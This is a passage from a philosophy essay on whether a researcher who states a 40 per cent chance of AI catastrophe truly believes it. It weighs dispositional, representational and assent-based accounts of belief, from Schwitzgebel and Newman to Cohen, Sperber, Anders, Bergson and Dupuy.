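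Trembling alone would not make Kaipeng an in-between case. Schwitzgebel accepts that a man who trembles on a glass floor high in the air still believes that it will hold him. His trembling is a narrow and arguably excusable failure to fit the profile of that belief, and he doesn't conclude that the floor will give way. Juliet's bias, by contrast, affects what she concludes about particular students. Whether Mara is an in-between case therefore depends largely on whether she is more like the man on the glass or more like Juliet.

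### Mara's profile

The table lists what one might expect of a person who believes there is a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe within ten years, provided that the person wants the world to survive and, like Mara, has normal emotions about other things.

| Expected tendency | Does Mara have it? | Excuse, if not |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the figure when asked, and defends it | Yes | |
| Changes it when she hears a good reason | Yes | |
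| Does something about the danger | Yes, as her job | |
| Would feel great relief if the ten years passed safely | Yes | |
| Saves somewhat less for old age | Not noticeably | Good: the expected difference is small |
| Takes precautions at home | None that we know of | Good: there is nothing to flee from |
| Sleeps badly on ordinary nights | No | Good: the risk on any one night is tiny, and people get used to a standing danger |
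| Feels dread when she thinks the danger through | No | Doubtful: habituation, or the difficulty of picturing it |
| Pictures the disaster | Hardly | Partial: nobody knows what it would look like |
| Takes a model she predicted more or less in her stride | No, it astonishes her | None that is obvious |

Having nothing to flee from can explain why Mara doesn't act, but not why she is calm. Passengers on a plane that is losing height are terrified even though they can't do anything either.

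Habituation is a better excuse for calm. A steeplejack who has climbed chimneys for twenty years no longer trembles, but he still clips on his rope and would be frightened if it slipped. His calm is limited to a situation he has grown used to, so nobody concludes that he has stopped believing the climb is dangerous. Mara could use this excuse if the subject had frightened her when she first took it up, but nothing in her case indicates that it did. The excuse probably doesn't work for Carlsmith, who laughed when he first heard of the danger and afterwards struggled to feel anything about it.

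She could also say that she isn't frightened because she can't picture what would happen. The experiments on fear suggest that this is true, but it is less clear that it excuses her. Imagining disasters is part of the skater's profile, so she would be explaining one missing part of the profile by pointing to another. Failing to picture a danger looks more like failing to take it in than like having the sun in one's eyes, which has nothing to do with how firmly the skater believes the ice is thin.

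On the other hand, a profile contains only what people ordinarily associate with a belief, and they may associate little fear with beliefs about remote, abstract dangers. If a colleague put a high probability on a financial crash in the 2030s, we would be mildly surprised to find her lying awake over it. If beliefs about AI catastrophe are similar, Mara needs no excuse for feeling little fear. But unlike a financial crash, extinction would kill her and everyone she loves, and Carlsmith evidently thought he should have felt more than he did. People don't have settled expectations about how someone who foresees an AI catastrophe should feel, so the most interesting row of the table is the least certain.

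Her astonishment is harder to excuse, because, as Schwitzgebel remarks, feelings that don't fit a belief are harder to explain away than conduct that doesn't. Joe might have many reasons not to mention his beer, but it is hard to imagine that he fully believes it is in the fridge and feels no surprise when the fridge is empty. Mara has the converse problem, since she is astonished by something she said she expected. Strictly, though, her astonishment counts against a different belief, that a model this good would probably exist by now, and she does seem to be in between on that. It counts against the 40 per cent only indirectly, because her argument for the figure relies on models improving about as fast as she says they will.

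As the case stands, Mara falls short of full belief in what she feels, what she imagines and what surprises her, but her reasoning is sound. This puts her much nearer to full belief than Kaipeng, and in some ways nearer to the man on the glass floor than to Juliet. If she would accept the school's offer and pay £650 for the credit with her own estimate written down in front of her, her reasoning would be failing too, and she would look much more like Juliet.

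### What the account adds to the list

A plain list of Mara's oddities gives her sleep and her pension the same weight as her astonishment. Asking which oddities can be excused adds no new facts, but it shows that her sleep and her pension don't count against her.

On this account, the word "believes" is useful because people who have some of the tendencies in a profile usually have the others, so we can infer the rest from a part. Someone who hears that Mara believes there is a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe will expect her to argue for that estimate, worry about catastrophe and not be amazed by progress in AI, and he will be partly wrong. A conference organiser who needs a speaker to defend a high estimate can say without qualification that she believes it. Her sister, who wants to know how she will take the next piece of news, needs a longer answer. The best short description of Mara's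 state of mind differs between the two conversations, though her state of mind is the same.

Schwitzgebel separates judging something, which can happen in a moment, from believing it, which involves the whole profile. Belief often follows judgment so quickly that nobody notices the difference. When he learns that John has replaced Georgia as head of department, he is immediately ready to take his questions to John and put his forms in John's box. He thinks larger judgments, such as that one's marriage is worth saving, take time and effort to spread through a person's life. He says that family matters more than work, yet he leaves early, comes home late and is more elated by his growing reputation than by his son's successes at school. When asked whether he really believes that family matters more, he answers, "kind of".

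Schwitzgebel's list of common in-between cases includes the developing belief, in which a person has part of a profile and is still acquiring the rest. This seems to fit Carlsmith well. His judgment that AI was dangerous was largely in place for years before his fear and surprise began to match it.

How people respond to their own inconsistency can also matter. *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief* (Schwitzgebel, 2021) considers a woman who says that junk food is unhealthy but keeps eating it. If she makes serious plans to stop, keeps it out of the house and feels guilty when she lapses, she already has much of the profile of someone who believes what she says, and stress may partly excuse the eating. Carlsmith's efforts to reconcile what he felt with what he thought count toward belief in the same way. A researcher who had never noticed such a mismatch in themselves would lack this sign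 of belief.

The account's boldest claim is that there are no facts about what a person believes beyond her tendencies. If two researchers had exactly the same tendencies, they could not differ in what they believed, whatever was going on in their brains. The account also rules out Mandelbaum's description of people with only part of the profile as believing two contradictory things. In *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective* (2022), Schwitzgebel argues that nobody can have the profiles of a believer and a disbeliever at once, any more than she can be both an extravert and an introvert. To make sense of the claim that someone believes both things, we would have to say in which respects she acts like a believer and in which like a disbeliever, and he thinks there would then be nothing left to add.

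### Rowbottom on degrees of belief

Darrell Rowbottom argued in 2007 that degrees of belief can also account for in-between belief. He proposed that being in between on a claim may just be having a degree of belief in it that is highly sensitive to context. On this view, Ben's confidence that the bridge is closed is high when he reads the email and low when he is half awake at the wheel. Mara's confidence in a catastrophe might be 0.4 at her desk and close to zero in her kitchen.

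Schwitzgebel objects that this leaves out a person's general attitude. Juliet still has a view about race and intelligence when she is mowing the lawn and thinking about neither, but Rowbottom's approach doesn't seem to identify it. This objection is not very strong, because Rowbottom could reply that her general attitude is the whole pattern of how confident she would be in each situation, much as a town's climate is its pattern of weather through the year. Schwitzgebel himself describes general attitudes by listing tendencies, so he can't easily object to an answer that also takes the form of a list.

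His other, better objection is that Juliet can sincerely judge that the races are equal while she is having a racist reaction, for instance when she undervalues a black student's essay on intellectual equality while agreeing with its conclusion. The judgment and the reaction happen at the same time, so nothing has shifted from one moment to the next. The same is true of Mara, who stays calm in bed while she goes through the argument and accepts its conclusion.

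A single number cannot describe both what she says and how calm she is at that moment. What she says fits a credence of 0.4. Suppose her calm would be normal in someone whose credence was 0.01. The average is about 0.2, but a person whose credence really was 0.2 would say 20 per cent and would argue with colleagues who said 40. That person would probably also be about as frightened as someone at 0.4, because fear responds so little to probability. A credence of 0.2 therefore fits neither what she says nor her calm. This is what Schwitzgebel means when he says that the range between full belief and none has several dimensions, so simple numbers are often inadequate.

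Numerical credences describe some cases well. Carlsmith's estimate of the risk rises and falls depending on which part of the argument he has in mind, and a credence that varies from day to day can describe that, but it doesn't describe his calm on the bus.

### Does a profile explain anything?

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, complain that Schwitzgebel describes behaviour without saying what causes it. Saying that Juliet tends to undervalue black students' essays doesn't tell us why she does, just as calling a glass fragile doesn't tell us what happens inside it when a blow breaks it. They hold that believing something means having a mental representation of it, structured roughly like a sentence, which the mind stores, retrieves and uses in reasoning. On their view, Juliet has an egalitarian belief and a racist one in separate compartments.

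They think psychologists have found regularities that only such representations can explain. Experimenters found that people asked to pick the spades and clubs out of a pack of cards were faster and made fewer mistakes than people asked to pick the cards that were neither diamonds nor hearts. Both instructions describe the same cards, so a tendency to sort one set is a tendency to sort the other. The difference must lie in how people represented the task, and the second representation contains two negations.

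Other findings concern how beliefs change. In a 1959 experiment, people spent a long time turning knobs, which bored them, and then agreed to tell the next participants that it had been fun. The experimenters paid some of them $20 for the lie and others $1. Asked afterwards what they really thought, those paid $1 reported liking the task more than those paid $20 did. According to Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, $20 was a good enough reason to lie and $1 was not, so the people paid $1 could keep thinking of themselves as decent only by coming to believe that they had told the truth. This is an example of dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs, which people relieve in whatever way is easiest.

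In another experiment, people ranked items such as music albums, chose between two they had ranked about equally, and then ranked the items again. The chosen item tended to rise and the rejected one to fall, even among people with amnesia, who could not remember their earlier choices. This is weaker evidence that choosing changes preferences than it seems, because the first ranking is only a rough measure of what people like. They probably chose the item they already slightly preferred, so the second ranking could move in that direction without any change of mind.

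They also cite the sleeper effect, in which a claim that someone rejected because it came from an untrustworthy newspaper grows more convincing over the following weeks, as the person stops associating it with its source. They find it hard to see how a mere tendency could get stronger while nobody was exercising it. People who have read "If there is a 3 then there is an 8" also respond faster to an 8 after a 3 flashes too briefly for them to notice. An 8 does not speed up their response to a 3 in the same way. Some part of the mind seems to follow the form of the sentence and draw the inference without the person knowing.

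Dissonance can explain a detail in one of Schwitzgebel's cases. Geraldine sincerely denies that her teenage son smokes marijuana, although she grows suspicious when he slouches home late with bloodshot eyes. Over lunch she deplores a friend's parenting because the friend's daughter uses drugs. Schwitzgebel includes this reaction as part of the pattern, and Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum explain it by saying that the talk of drugs brings up two conflicting beliefs about her son, and she relieves the discomfort by criticizing her friend.

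That suggests a further test for Mara. If she has two contradictory beliefs about the future, her friend's question should make her uncomfortable, and she should try to relieve the discomfort, perhaps by lowering her estimate to 30 per cent or scorning a colleague who has just bought a holiday home. But she calmly answers that she does believe the 40 per cent, and does nothing more. One calm answer proves little, but it isn't what dissonance theory predicts for someone with contradictory beliefs.

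In his 2022 paper, Schwitzgebel replies that an explanation is worth having only if there is good evidence that it is true. Something in the brain explains why extraverts go to parties, but that doesn't show that every extravert has a switch there set to "E", and we need not define extraversion as having one. He allows that believers may turn out to have the representations that Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum describe, but he doesn't make them part of what belief is. In *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism* (2022), a post on his blog The Splintered Mind, he imagines an alien who goes to the fridge for beer, says that there is beer in it and is surprised to find none. He thinks we would rightly say that the alien believed there was beer in the fridge, even if we knew nothing about how its mind was built.

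He has since argued against representationalism. *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!* (2023) is his chapter for *The Nature of Belief* (Oxford University Press, 2026), which he edited with Jonathan Lewis-Jong. In *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief* (2025), an excerpt on his blog, he considers Cynthia, who knows there are four bottles of Lucky Lager in her refrigerator door. She also seems to believe that there are at least three bottles, that there is cheap beer in the kitchen, and so on. If such beliefs can vary in nine ways, with ten possibilities for each, there are a billion of them. Storing even 1 per cent of them as separate sentences would take ten million sentences.

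The usual answer is that Cynthia stores a few of these beliefs and can quickly work out the others. But people can quickly work out many things they don't yet believe. Anyone who knows that a number is divisible by 3 only if its digits add up to a multiple of 3 can soon see that 112 isn't divisible by 3, though hardly anyone believed this before adding up the digits. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum suggested that reaction times would show which beliefs a person stores, since someone who stores the belief that there are eight planets should confirm it faster than the claim that there are fewer than 127. Schwitzgebel doubts that anyone could separate this difference from the time it takes to understand the words. The same difficulty arises for Mara, who might store a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe, a 60 per cent chance of safety, or only the steps of an argument from which she works out both.

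Schwitzgebel's criticism raises problems for the simplest version of the view that beliefs are stored sentences, but it doesn't show that profiles explain what the sentences were meant to explain. The profile account doesn't tell us why a talking machine moved Carlsmith when ten years of argument had not, or whether Mara would calm down more slowly in a hotel. Predicting such things requires a theory of the underlying mental processes, and Schwitzgebel can adopt one without giving up the profile. Some of the remaining dispute is about how to use the word "belief". In the comments under his 2022 post, Schwitzgebel says he would settle that by asking which use is more helpful, and admits that his case would be weaker if Mandelbaum were exactly right about how the mind works. *lack of attitude* (2026), another chapter in the Oxford volume, criticises both sides and proposes a more complex view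 based on models.

### Do beliefs have profiles at all?

Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, object that a belief by itself doesn't incline anyone to do anything. Socrates believed that the cup contained hemlock, and he drank it. A person who wants a beer and learns that there is some in the fridge will go and get it, but a strict teetotaller may throw it out. They think this example misleads us because so many people happen to want beer. Most people who believe that Napoleon died on St Helena will never do anything about it. Moore and Botterill compare defining a belief by its usual effects to defining the distance between two places by how long the journey takes on various kinds of transport.

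They also think that Schwitzgebel lumps together cases with different causes. A man who is slowly forgetting an old friend's name still has the information but has trouble retrieving it. Someone who believes in God in church and argues for atheism in a seminar has two conflicting beliefs. Ben and Juliet probably have conscious beliefs that conflict with unconscious processes. Calling all these people in between hides the differences, as a doctor would by telling every patient that he was partly well. Their approach raises the useful questions of whether Mara's estimate fails to reach the system that produces fear, or whether some second belief keeps her calm.

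Schwitzgebel's 2002 paper contains part of an answer to the argument about Socrates. He agrees that nobody can list what a believer will do without mentioning what else she believes and wants. But he isn't trying to define beliefs in purely physical terms, as some earlier philosophers had hoped to, so this doesn't defeat his account. A profile can include going to the fridge if one wants a beer, and it also includes inferences and feelings, some of which depend less on what a person wants. Someone who believes that Napoleon died on St Helena will conclude that he died on an island, and will be puzzled by a plaque in Paris marking the house where he died. Moore and Botterill would point out that this profile is thin, but it is enough to distinguish people who hold the belief from people who don't.

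New beliefs are a further difficulty, because people have had little chance to form expectations about them. Schwitzgebel says that we can extend what we know of other beliefs even to the belief that Ed's bowling ball is full of custard, which presumably nobody has held. This works well because we know what people do with bowling balls. The profile in Mara's table is likewise based on beliefs about thin ice and lumps, so its inclusion of fear is only as reliable as the comparison with them.

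Moore and Botterill conclude that beliefs are information, not attitudes, and that a person may or may not use this information. It can go unused for years and then start to matter. Few shoppers thought anything of a sneeze in the supermarket until the pandemic made it a sign of danger. Mara's estimate might likewise be information that she has not yet connected to the rest of her thinking. But the shoppers ignored sneezes because they had no reason to care about them, whereas Mara wants to live and knows that the catastrophe would kill her. Calling her estimate information therefore does not explain her calm.

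A reader of Schwitzgebel's blog suggested in 2022 that stored representations make better sense of beliefs like "I'm a loser", because the behaviour that goes with such a belief goes with many others too. Schwitzgebel agreed that it is unclear what belongs in the profile for this belief, but replied that it should be. Believing that you are a loser means things like having low ambitions, thinking insults are deserved and being unsurprised by failure, and no one can say exactly where the belief begins. He contrasted it with knowing that Sacramento is the capital of California, which is more like having a piece of information ready to retrieve. That concedes something to Moore and Botterill, because it suggests that his account suits some beliefs much better than others. When Mara enters 40 per cent on a survey form, her belief is like the one about Sacramento, and her calm is irrelevant to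 whether she has it. If the figure is also meant to be her view of what the next ten years may hold for her and everyone she knows, it is more like the belief that you are a loser, and her calm counts against her having it.

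## Assenting to a catastrophe without believing in it

When Mara writes 40 per cent on a survey form, she is reporting a conclusion she reached earlier, perhaps by working through an argument or talking to colleagues. Several philosophers have thought that people can assent to a claim, sincerely and for good reasons, without quite believing it. If they are right, the way Mara reached her figure may help explain why it affects her so little.

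### How people arrive at a p(doom)

Researchers have no standard method for estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), each estimate combines one person's judgments about several things, including how soon advanced AI will arrive, how hard it will be to align and how well governments will manage it. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, observes that experts rely on best guesses because they have little empirical evidence, and suggests that policymakers could ask for more than probabilities. Hinton, who called his own figure a wild guess, told CNN that everybody else's is one too, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

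Some people do calculate their estimates, however. Carlsmith's 2021 report reached 5 per cent by multiplying six probabilities, each of which assumed that the earlier steps had happened. He gave a 65 per cent chance that by 2070 people would be able to build AI systems that plan and act capably on their own. He then put 80 per cent on strong incentives to build them, 40 per cent on safe versions being much harder to build than dangerous but tempting ones, 65 per cent on some of the dangerous ones seeking power in very damaging ways, 40 per cent on their taking power from humanity altogether, and 95 per cent on this being a permanent disaster. If he had used 60 per cent instead of 40 both times, the result would have been 11.6 per cent, and it is hard to think of anything he could have observed in 2021 that would have shown which figure to use.

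Carlsmith worked backwards from his estimate of a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe and came to think it was too low. If there is a 65 per cent chance that machines better than people at science, strategy and persuasion will exist, then the chance of catastrophe once they exist is 0.05 ÷ 0.65, or about 8 per cent. He tried to imagine facing such a machine and feeling 92 per cent sure that things would be all right, but he expected to be far more frightened than that. His revised estimate therefore depended partly on a prediction of how he would feel.

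Other people take their figure, or part of it, from colleagues. A newcomer who respects one person who says 10 per cent and another who says 70 may settle on 40 before she has examined either case. The experts she might defer to also disagree widely. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who says 99 per cent, with the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, who puts the chance at effectively zero. In Field's survey, the experts who knew least about the main ideas in AI safety were also the least worried. This may be because the arguments convince people who study them, but people who are already worried also have more reason to study them, and they may well pick up their teachers' numbers along with the arguments.

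People sometimes state a probability only because someone asked for one. Carlsmith imagines a questioner who demands to know the probability that the next president will be a potato. The person answers one in 10⁵⁰, then on reflection one in 10⁴⁰, and the questioner points out that the second answer is billions of times higher. Carlsmith calls such answers "number-noises", and thinks it would be silly to suppose that the person had a complete set of probabilities in mind that changed between the two answers. He does think rough estimates of AI risk are worth arguing about, unlike estimates about potatoes. But a researcher on a conference panel may produce her first estimate in much the same way, then repeat it for years because people remember it.

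Mara's 40 per cent could have several of these origins at once. Suppose she gave an 80 per cent chance that extremely capable AI would arrive within ten years, a 70 per cent chance that nobody would have aligned it by then, and a 70 per cent chance that this would end in catastrophe. Multiplying these gives 39.2 per cent, which she rounded to 40 more readily because a colleague she admires also says 40.

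She can still give the figure sincerely and believe it. A plumber who works out his tax bill by multiplication, rounds it to the nearest hundred pounds and relies on his accountant for the difficult part still believes the result and is miserable about it. Unlike her, though, he has already experienced the kind of event he expects.

### Newman on notional and real assent

The English theologian John Henry Newman thought that experience of this kind greatly affects how people hold a claim. In his *Grammar of Assent* (1870), he tried to explain how ordinary believers could be certain of religious claims they couldn't prove.

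In *Notional and Real Assent*, a chapter of that book, Newman distinguishes assent from inference. A farmer who says that the hay harvest will be good if the weather lasts is inferring, because he accepts the conclusion only conditionally. If he says that in his opinion the harvest will be good, he is assenting to the claim that a good harvest is probable, and he may keep that view after forgetting his reasons. Assent is real when a person has an actual thing in mind, usually through an image drawn from experience, and notional when he has only an abstraction in mind. Newman insisted that assent has no degrees. A notional assent can be as sincere and complete as a real one, but it influences the person less, because concrete things affect people more than abstract ones do.

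One of Newman's examples in *Real Assents* is a letter in which the Duke of Wellington warned the public about the state of Britain's defences. People of all classes read it and nobody disputed it, yet for years they did nothing. Eleven years later, French colonels turned angrily on Britain after an attempt on the life of Louis Napoleon. According to Newman, the public could then imagine the danger Wellington had described, and volunteer forces began to form. Carlsmith similarly stayed calm through ten years of argument about AI risk, then became worried once he had talked to AI systems.

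When Mara agrees that a catastrophe is 40 per cent likely, she has in mind the steps of an argument and hardly any image, so by Newman's test her assent is notional. Newman was willing to use "belief" as another name for real assent. In his vocabulary, Mara assents to the 40 per cent without believing it, although her assent is not half-hearted.

Newman also describes a weaker state, which he calls profession, in which people repeat what their party or their teacher holds. People can do this even when they know the arguments, as a careless schoolboy does when he learns Euclid's proofs by heart. Mara is unlike the schoolboy, because she knows which steps of her argument are weakest and what would change her mind. She is more like the people in another of his examples, who accept a calculation that the stars are billions of miles away. Nobody can grasp a billion, Newman says, so they assent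 to the truth of the statement rather than to the statement itself. Similarly, Mara may be confident that 40 per cent is the right answer to her sum without having taken in what the sum is about.

Newman has a quicker argument for the same verdict, but it applies to too many cases. He held that every assent to a probability is notional, because "probable" is an abstract word. By that rule, Mara's assent to a 40 per cent chance that a lump is malignant would be notional, even though it would keep her awake. So a person can respond strongly to a probability if she can picture the outcome. The test should therefore be whether she has an image, as it is in the rest of Newman's account.

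That test partly explains her bad evenings. A demonstration gives her something to see and hear, and for a few hours her assent is closer to real. Newman thought people had to seek out and cultivate the experiences behind such images. He valued meditation on the Gospels because people who have heard them since childhood can become too familiar with the words to feel their force. Mara does not meditate on what she has seen in this way, and its effect fades.

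### Acceptance as a policy

A barrister may think that her client is guilty and still reason from the premise that he is innocent. In *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992), the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen uses cases like this to distinguish belief from acceptance. He defines belief as a disposition to feel that something is true when one considers it, and acceptance as a policy of using it as a premise in deciding what to think or do, whether or not it feels true. People can choose to accept a claim but not to feel that it is true. Anyone who accepts some premises is also committed to accepting whatever she can see follows from them, whereas people often fail to feel the truth of what follows from their beliefs.

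Cohen's account offers an attractive explanation of a calculated p(doom). Once Mara has accepted probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7, she has to accept their product, 39.2 per cent, even if it doesn't feel true. She might then defend the figure because accepting those probabilities committed her to it.

Whether she is in this position depends on how true the figure seems to her. If 5 per cent and 90 per cent both seem plainly wrong, and 40 seems about right, she believes it by Cohen's test. Her calm is irrelevant, because feeling that something is true is different from being frightened by it. The plumber would feel that his tax bill was correct even if he were rich enough not to mind paying it. Mara tells her friend that she really does believe the figure. That is some evidence of belief, though someone who felt committed to a premise might say the same. She could also test herself by arguing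 for 5 per cent for an afternoon. If 5 per cent came to seem as natural to her as 40, her attachment to 40 would look like a policy of using that figure rather than a belief in it.

Michael Bratman, an American philosopher who works on planning, distinguished belief from acceptance differently in "Practical Reasoning and Acceptance in a Context", also from 1992. He argued that a person's beliefs should depend on the evidence and should not change merely because she turns to another task, whereas what she accepts can change for practical reasons. In one of his examples, he thinks his chair and his tall ladder are both very likely to be sound, and equally so. He takes this for granted when he sits down but not when he is about to climb, because a mistake would be much more dangerous. In another, he assumes that every contractor will charge the highest price in the estimate when he is deciding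 whether he can afford some building work, but he would reason from a lower figure if someone offered him a bet on the total cost.

The school-fee offer in the last two sections can serve as Bratman's test. If Mara reasons from 40 per cent in the laboratory but would pay £650 at home, with her own estimate in front of her and no new evidence, the estimate looks like a premise that she accepts for work. She would have a practical reason to accept such a premise, because it would be hard to design safeguards for a machine while reconsidering every day whether it needs any.

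However, for that purpose she need only assume that the machine may be dangerous. An engineer can design a safeguard without a view on whether the chance of catastrophe is 40 per cent or 15. Mara gives a specific figure even when a friend asks outside work, and she defends it as the one the evidence supports. People treat their beliefs this way, so acceptance in Bratman's sense probably doesn't describe her attitude, unless she fails the test.

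### Beliefs held on the strength of other beliefs

In the 1970s the French anthropologist Dan Sperber wrote about the Dorze of southern Ethiopia, who told him that leopards are Christian animals and observe the fasts of the Ethiopian Orthodox Church. Yet the Dorze guarded their livestock as carefully on Wednesdays and Fridays, which are fast days, as on any other day. Sperber did not think they were lying or confused about leopards.

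He later explained such cases by distinguishing two kinds of belief. An intuitive belief comes from perception or from simple, unconscious inference, and people use it directly, as when someone sees a leopard near the goats and runs to drive it off. A person holds a reflective belief because another belief supports it, such as the belief that the elders say so or that someone has proved it. People can therefore believe claims they only partly understand. In one of Sperber's examples, a teacher tells a girl that there are male and female plants. She can't see what this could mean, since plants don't look to her like men or women, but she trusts the teacher and so believes that it is true in some sense.

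One test of which kind of belief someone has is whether it affects her everyday expectations when she isn't thinking about its source or the argument for it. The Dorze belief that leopards fast has no such effect. Mara's estimate has some effect on her at work, but her forecast that a very good model would soon exist evidently does not affect whatever produces her surprise. Sperber could say that the forecast was reflective, and that she went on expecting machines to behave like the ones she grew up with. This resembles the proposal that she has contradictory beliefs in separate compartments, except that her two beliefs would be of different kinds, so considering them together would not be enough to remove the conflict. That fits her better, because she has considered them together many times and the conflict remains.

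By this test, her 40 per cent is a reflective belief, since it depends on an argument and she would give it up if the argument failed. But people can hold reflective beliefs with complete conviction and understand them fully. Nearly everyone's belief that the Earth goes round the Sun is reflective, and so are most of a physicist's beliefs about electrons. Mara may lack a full understanding of the word "catastrophe". Like the girl with the plants, she may have only a vague idea of what it would be, even though she can explain why it might happen.

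### Anders and Bergson

If people cannot grasp what the word stands for, that may not be any particular researcher's fault. Günther Anders, a German philosopher who campaigned against nuclear weapons, argued in *The Obsolescence of Man* (1956) that people can now produce far more than they can imagine, and imagine more than they can feel. A bomber crew can kill a hundred thousand people in a morning, though no member of the crew could picture that many deaths or grieve for more than a few of them. Anders thought some events are too large to take in, and he called them "supraliminal", in contrast to what psychologists call subliminal stimuli, which are too faint to notice.

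On this view, Mara's calm reflects the size of the event rather than her credence. But some people do feel a danger of this size, including Carlsmith's frightened colleagues and the student who replied to him. Anders could answer that they fear for themselves and the people they know, which humans are well able to do, and that nobody feels fear in proportion to eight billion deaths. This seems right, but it makes Mara's calm harder to understand, because the prospect of her own death would be enough to frighten her. Anders did not offer the limit as an excuse. He thought that people had a duty to stretch their imagination and to have the courage to be afraid.

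In *The Two Sources of Morality and Religion*, Henri Bergson describes a state closer to Mara's. He was a boy when Prussia defeated France in 1871, and for the next twelve or fifteen years he and his generation thought another war was imminent. After that, war seemed to them "at once probable and impossible". The words called up no image, and the idea stayed abstract until the last hours, when war was obviously unavoidable but they still hoped to avoid it. On 4 August 1914 he opened *Le Matin*, read that Germany had declared war on France, and felt as though a creature had escaped from a storybook and quietly sat down in the room. He was horrified, but above all he felt a kind of admiration at how smoothly something so terrible had passed from the abstract to the concrete.

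Nobody can coherently think that an event is both probable and impossible, but the phrase describes well someone who judges one thing and expects another. If Mara is in this state, a demonstration astonishes her because it shows that something she had called likely is possible.

Bergson told the story to make a point about fear. He suggested that in a sudden emergency the mind protects itself from paralysis by treating the event as a sort of person, mischievous but familiar. He had just quoted the American psychologist William James, who was lying awake in bed when the California earthquake of 1906 began and felt delight, greeting it almost as an acquaintance. Bergson also recalled that when he was young his horse had bolted at the sight of a man on a tall bicycle. He knew what to do as well as any riding-school pupil, but he had only considered such an accident in the abstract. When it happened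 he felt no fear, only a wish to show the accident what he could do.

This may explain why people are sometimes calm when the danger arrives, but it doesn't explain decades of calm beforehand. Bergson's remark about the missing image is a better clue to that. Mara's pattern is also the reverse of his, since she is calm in advance and shaken when something happens, although she is reacting to a sign of the catastrophe rather than the catastrophe itself.

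### Dupuy's doomsaying

The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy has made Bergson's memory part of a general theory of why people fail to prevent disasters. His 2005 paper *Rational Choice before the Apocalypse* criticizes the precautionary principle, which says that a lack of scientific certainty should not delay measures against grave and irreversible harm. Dupuy objects that the principle implies people hesitate because they are unsure. He thinks people often know enough, but writes that "we do not believe what we know".

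Dupuy's evidence is mostly historical. He says that before anyone had thought of the precautionary principle, governments waited for the disasters they knew about to happen instead of preventing them. He also cites an English researcher's finding that communities tend to recognise a risk only to the extent that they think it has a solution. In *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*, he recalls that the Auschwitz survivor Primo Levi, trying to understand why many European Jews refused until the very end to believe in the extermination, quoted an old German adage that things that are not morally possible cannot exist.

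Dupuy's slogan does not fit Mara exactly, because he is writing about people who know that a disaster is coming, and she thinks it somewhat more likely that it isn't. He would not count her probability estimate as knowledge anyway. He complains that since the statistician Leonard Savage worked out a theory of subjective probability in the 1950s, economists have treated every kind of uncertainty like a bet on a die, assigning a number to whatever they don't know. He thinks a unique catastrophe is uncertain in a different way, which further research may not remove. On his view, the thing Mara knows but doesn't believe would have to be simpler, perhaps that the catastrophe is a real possibility.

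Dupuy takes his explanation from another remark of Bergson's, that an artist creates the possibility of a work at the same time as the work. Before the work exists, nobody could have called it possible, but afterwards it seems to have been possible all along. Dupuy thinks disasters are like this. People don't believe in them beforehand, but once disasters happen, they seem part of the normal order of things. So successful prevention always looks like wasted effort, because a disaster that never happened still seems impossible.

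As a remedy, Dupuy proposes that people think of the future as fixed, rather than as a tree whose branches are all still open. They should imagine themselves after the catastrophe and look back at what they are doing now. In *Living with uncertainty*, Dupuy and Grinbaum (2005) recommend the same approach to dangers such as abrupt climate change, basing a project on a fixed future that one does not want. Dupuy's model is postwar French economic planning. The planners announced a future attractive enough for people to want and credible enough for them to act on, and people brought it about by acting on it.

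A forecast of disaster does not close the loop in this way. If people believe it and prevent the disaster, the future they treated as fixed was never going to happen, and if it really was fixed, they could not have prevented it. Dupuy raises this objection himself and replies that people should picture a catastrophe credible enough to make them prevent it, "barring an accident". The accident has a small probability, *ε*, and prevention works with probability 1 − *ε*. If *ε* were zero, the future would contain no catastrophe to frighten people into acting. He denies that this is an ordinary small risk, because he holds that there is only one future and the accident is already part of it. He says this future is partly indeterminate, rather as a quantum particle can be in two states at once.

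The objection applies to treating the disaster itself as fixed. It doesn't show that a fixed future makes action pointless, since if people avert a disaster, it may always have been true that they would avert it by doing exactly what they did. Dupuy avoids the contradiction by making the disaster very improbable, but this weakens his remedy, because people find improbable disasters especially easy to dismiss. The remedy would also be an odd one for Mara, who would have to lower her estimate from 40 per cent to a tiny chance and yet somehow regard the disaster as more real.

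Someone could follow Dupuy's advice without his metaphysics by planning as though the catastrophe were certain, the way Bratman's builder plans for the highest prices. But that would only be acceptance, and Dupuy wants people to believe. Anders's story about Noah, which Dupuy likes to retell, may better show how this could happen. Noah, tired of warning people who do not listen, goes out in sackcloth and ashes as if in mourning. A crowd gathers and asks who has died. He says that they have, and when they ask when, he says tomorrow. That evening a carpenter comes to his door and offers to help him build the ark, so that what Noah said may turn out to be false. Noah had let his neighbours see someone grieving for them, without giving them new information or a theory of time. Newman thought an assent needed this sort of image before it could become real.

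### Changing jobs because of a number

Wellington's readers agreed with him and did nothing, whereas Mara changed her life. Suppose that before she took her current job she designed computer chips, which she enjoyed and which paid more. She left because she had worked out that the chance of catastrophe was about 40 per cent, and she would have stayed if the answer had been one in a million.

Newman thought that, broadly speaking, notional assent does not affect conduct. Nobody, he wrote, "will die for his own calculations". But Mara has given up money and years for hers. He might reply that her motives came from elsewhere, since he held that hope, fear, ambition and affection move people to act, and that images matter because they arouse these. Mara loves her sister, for instance, and can easily picture her. From the calculation she learned what her sister needed protecting from. This is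 plausible, but it means that a notional assent can direct a great deal of conduct once a person cares about something it bears on. Parents vaccinate their children against diseases they have never seen and cannot picture, relying on statistics and often feeling no fear, and nobody concludes that they don't believe the statistics.

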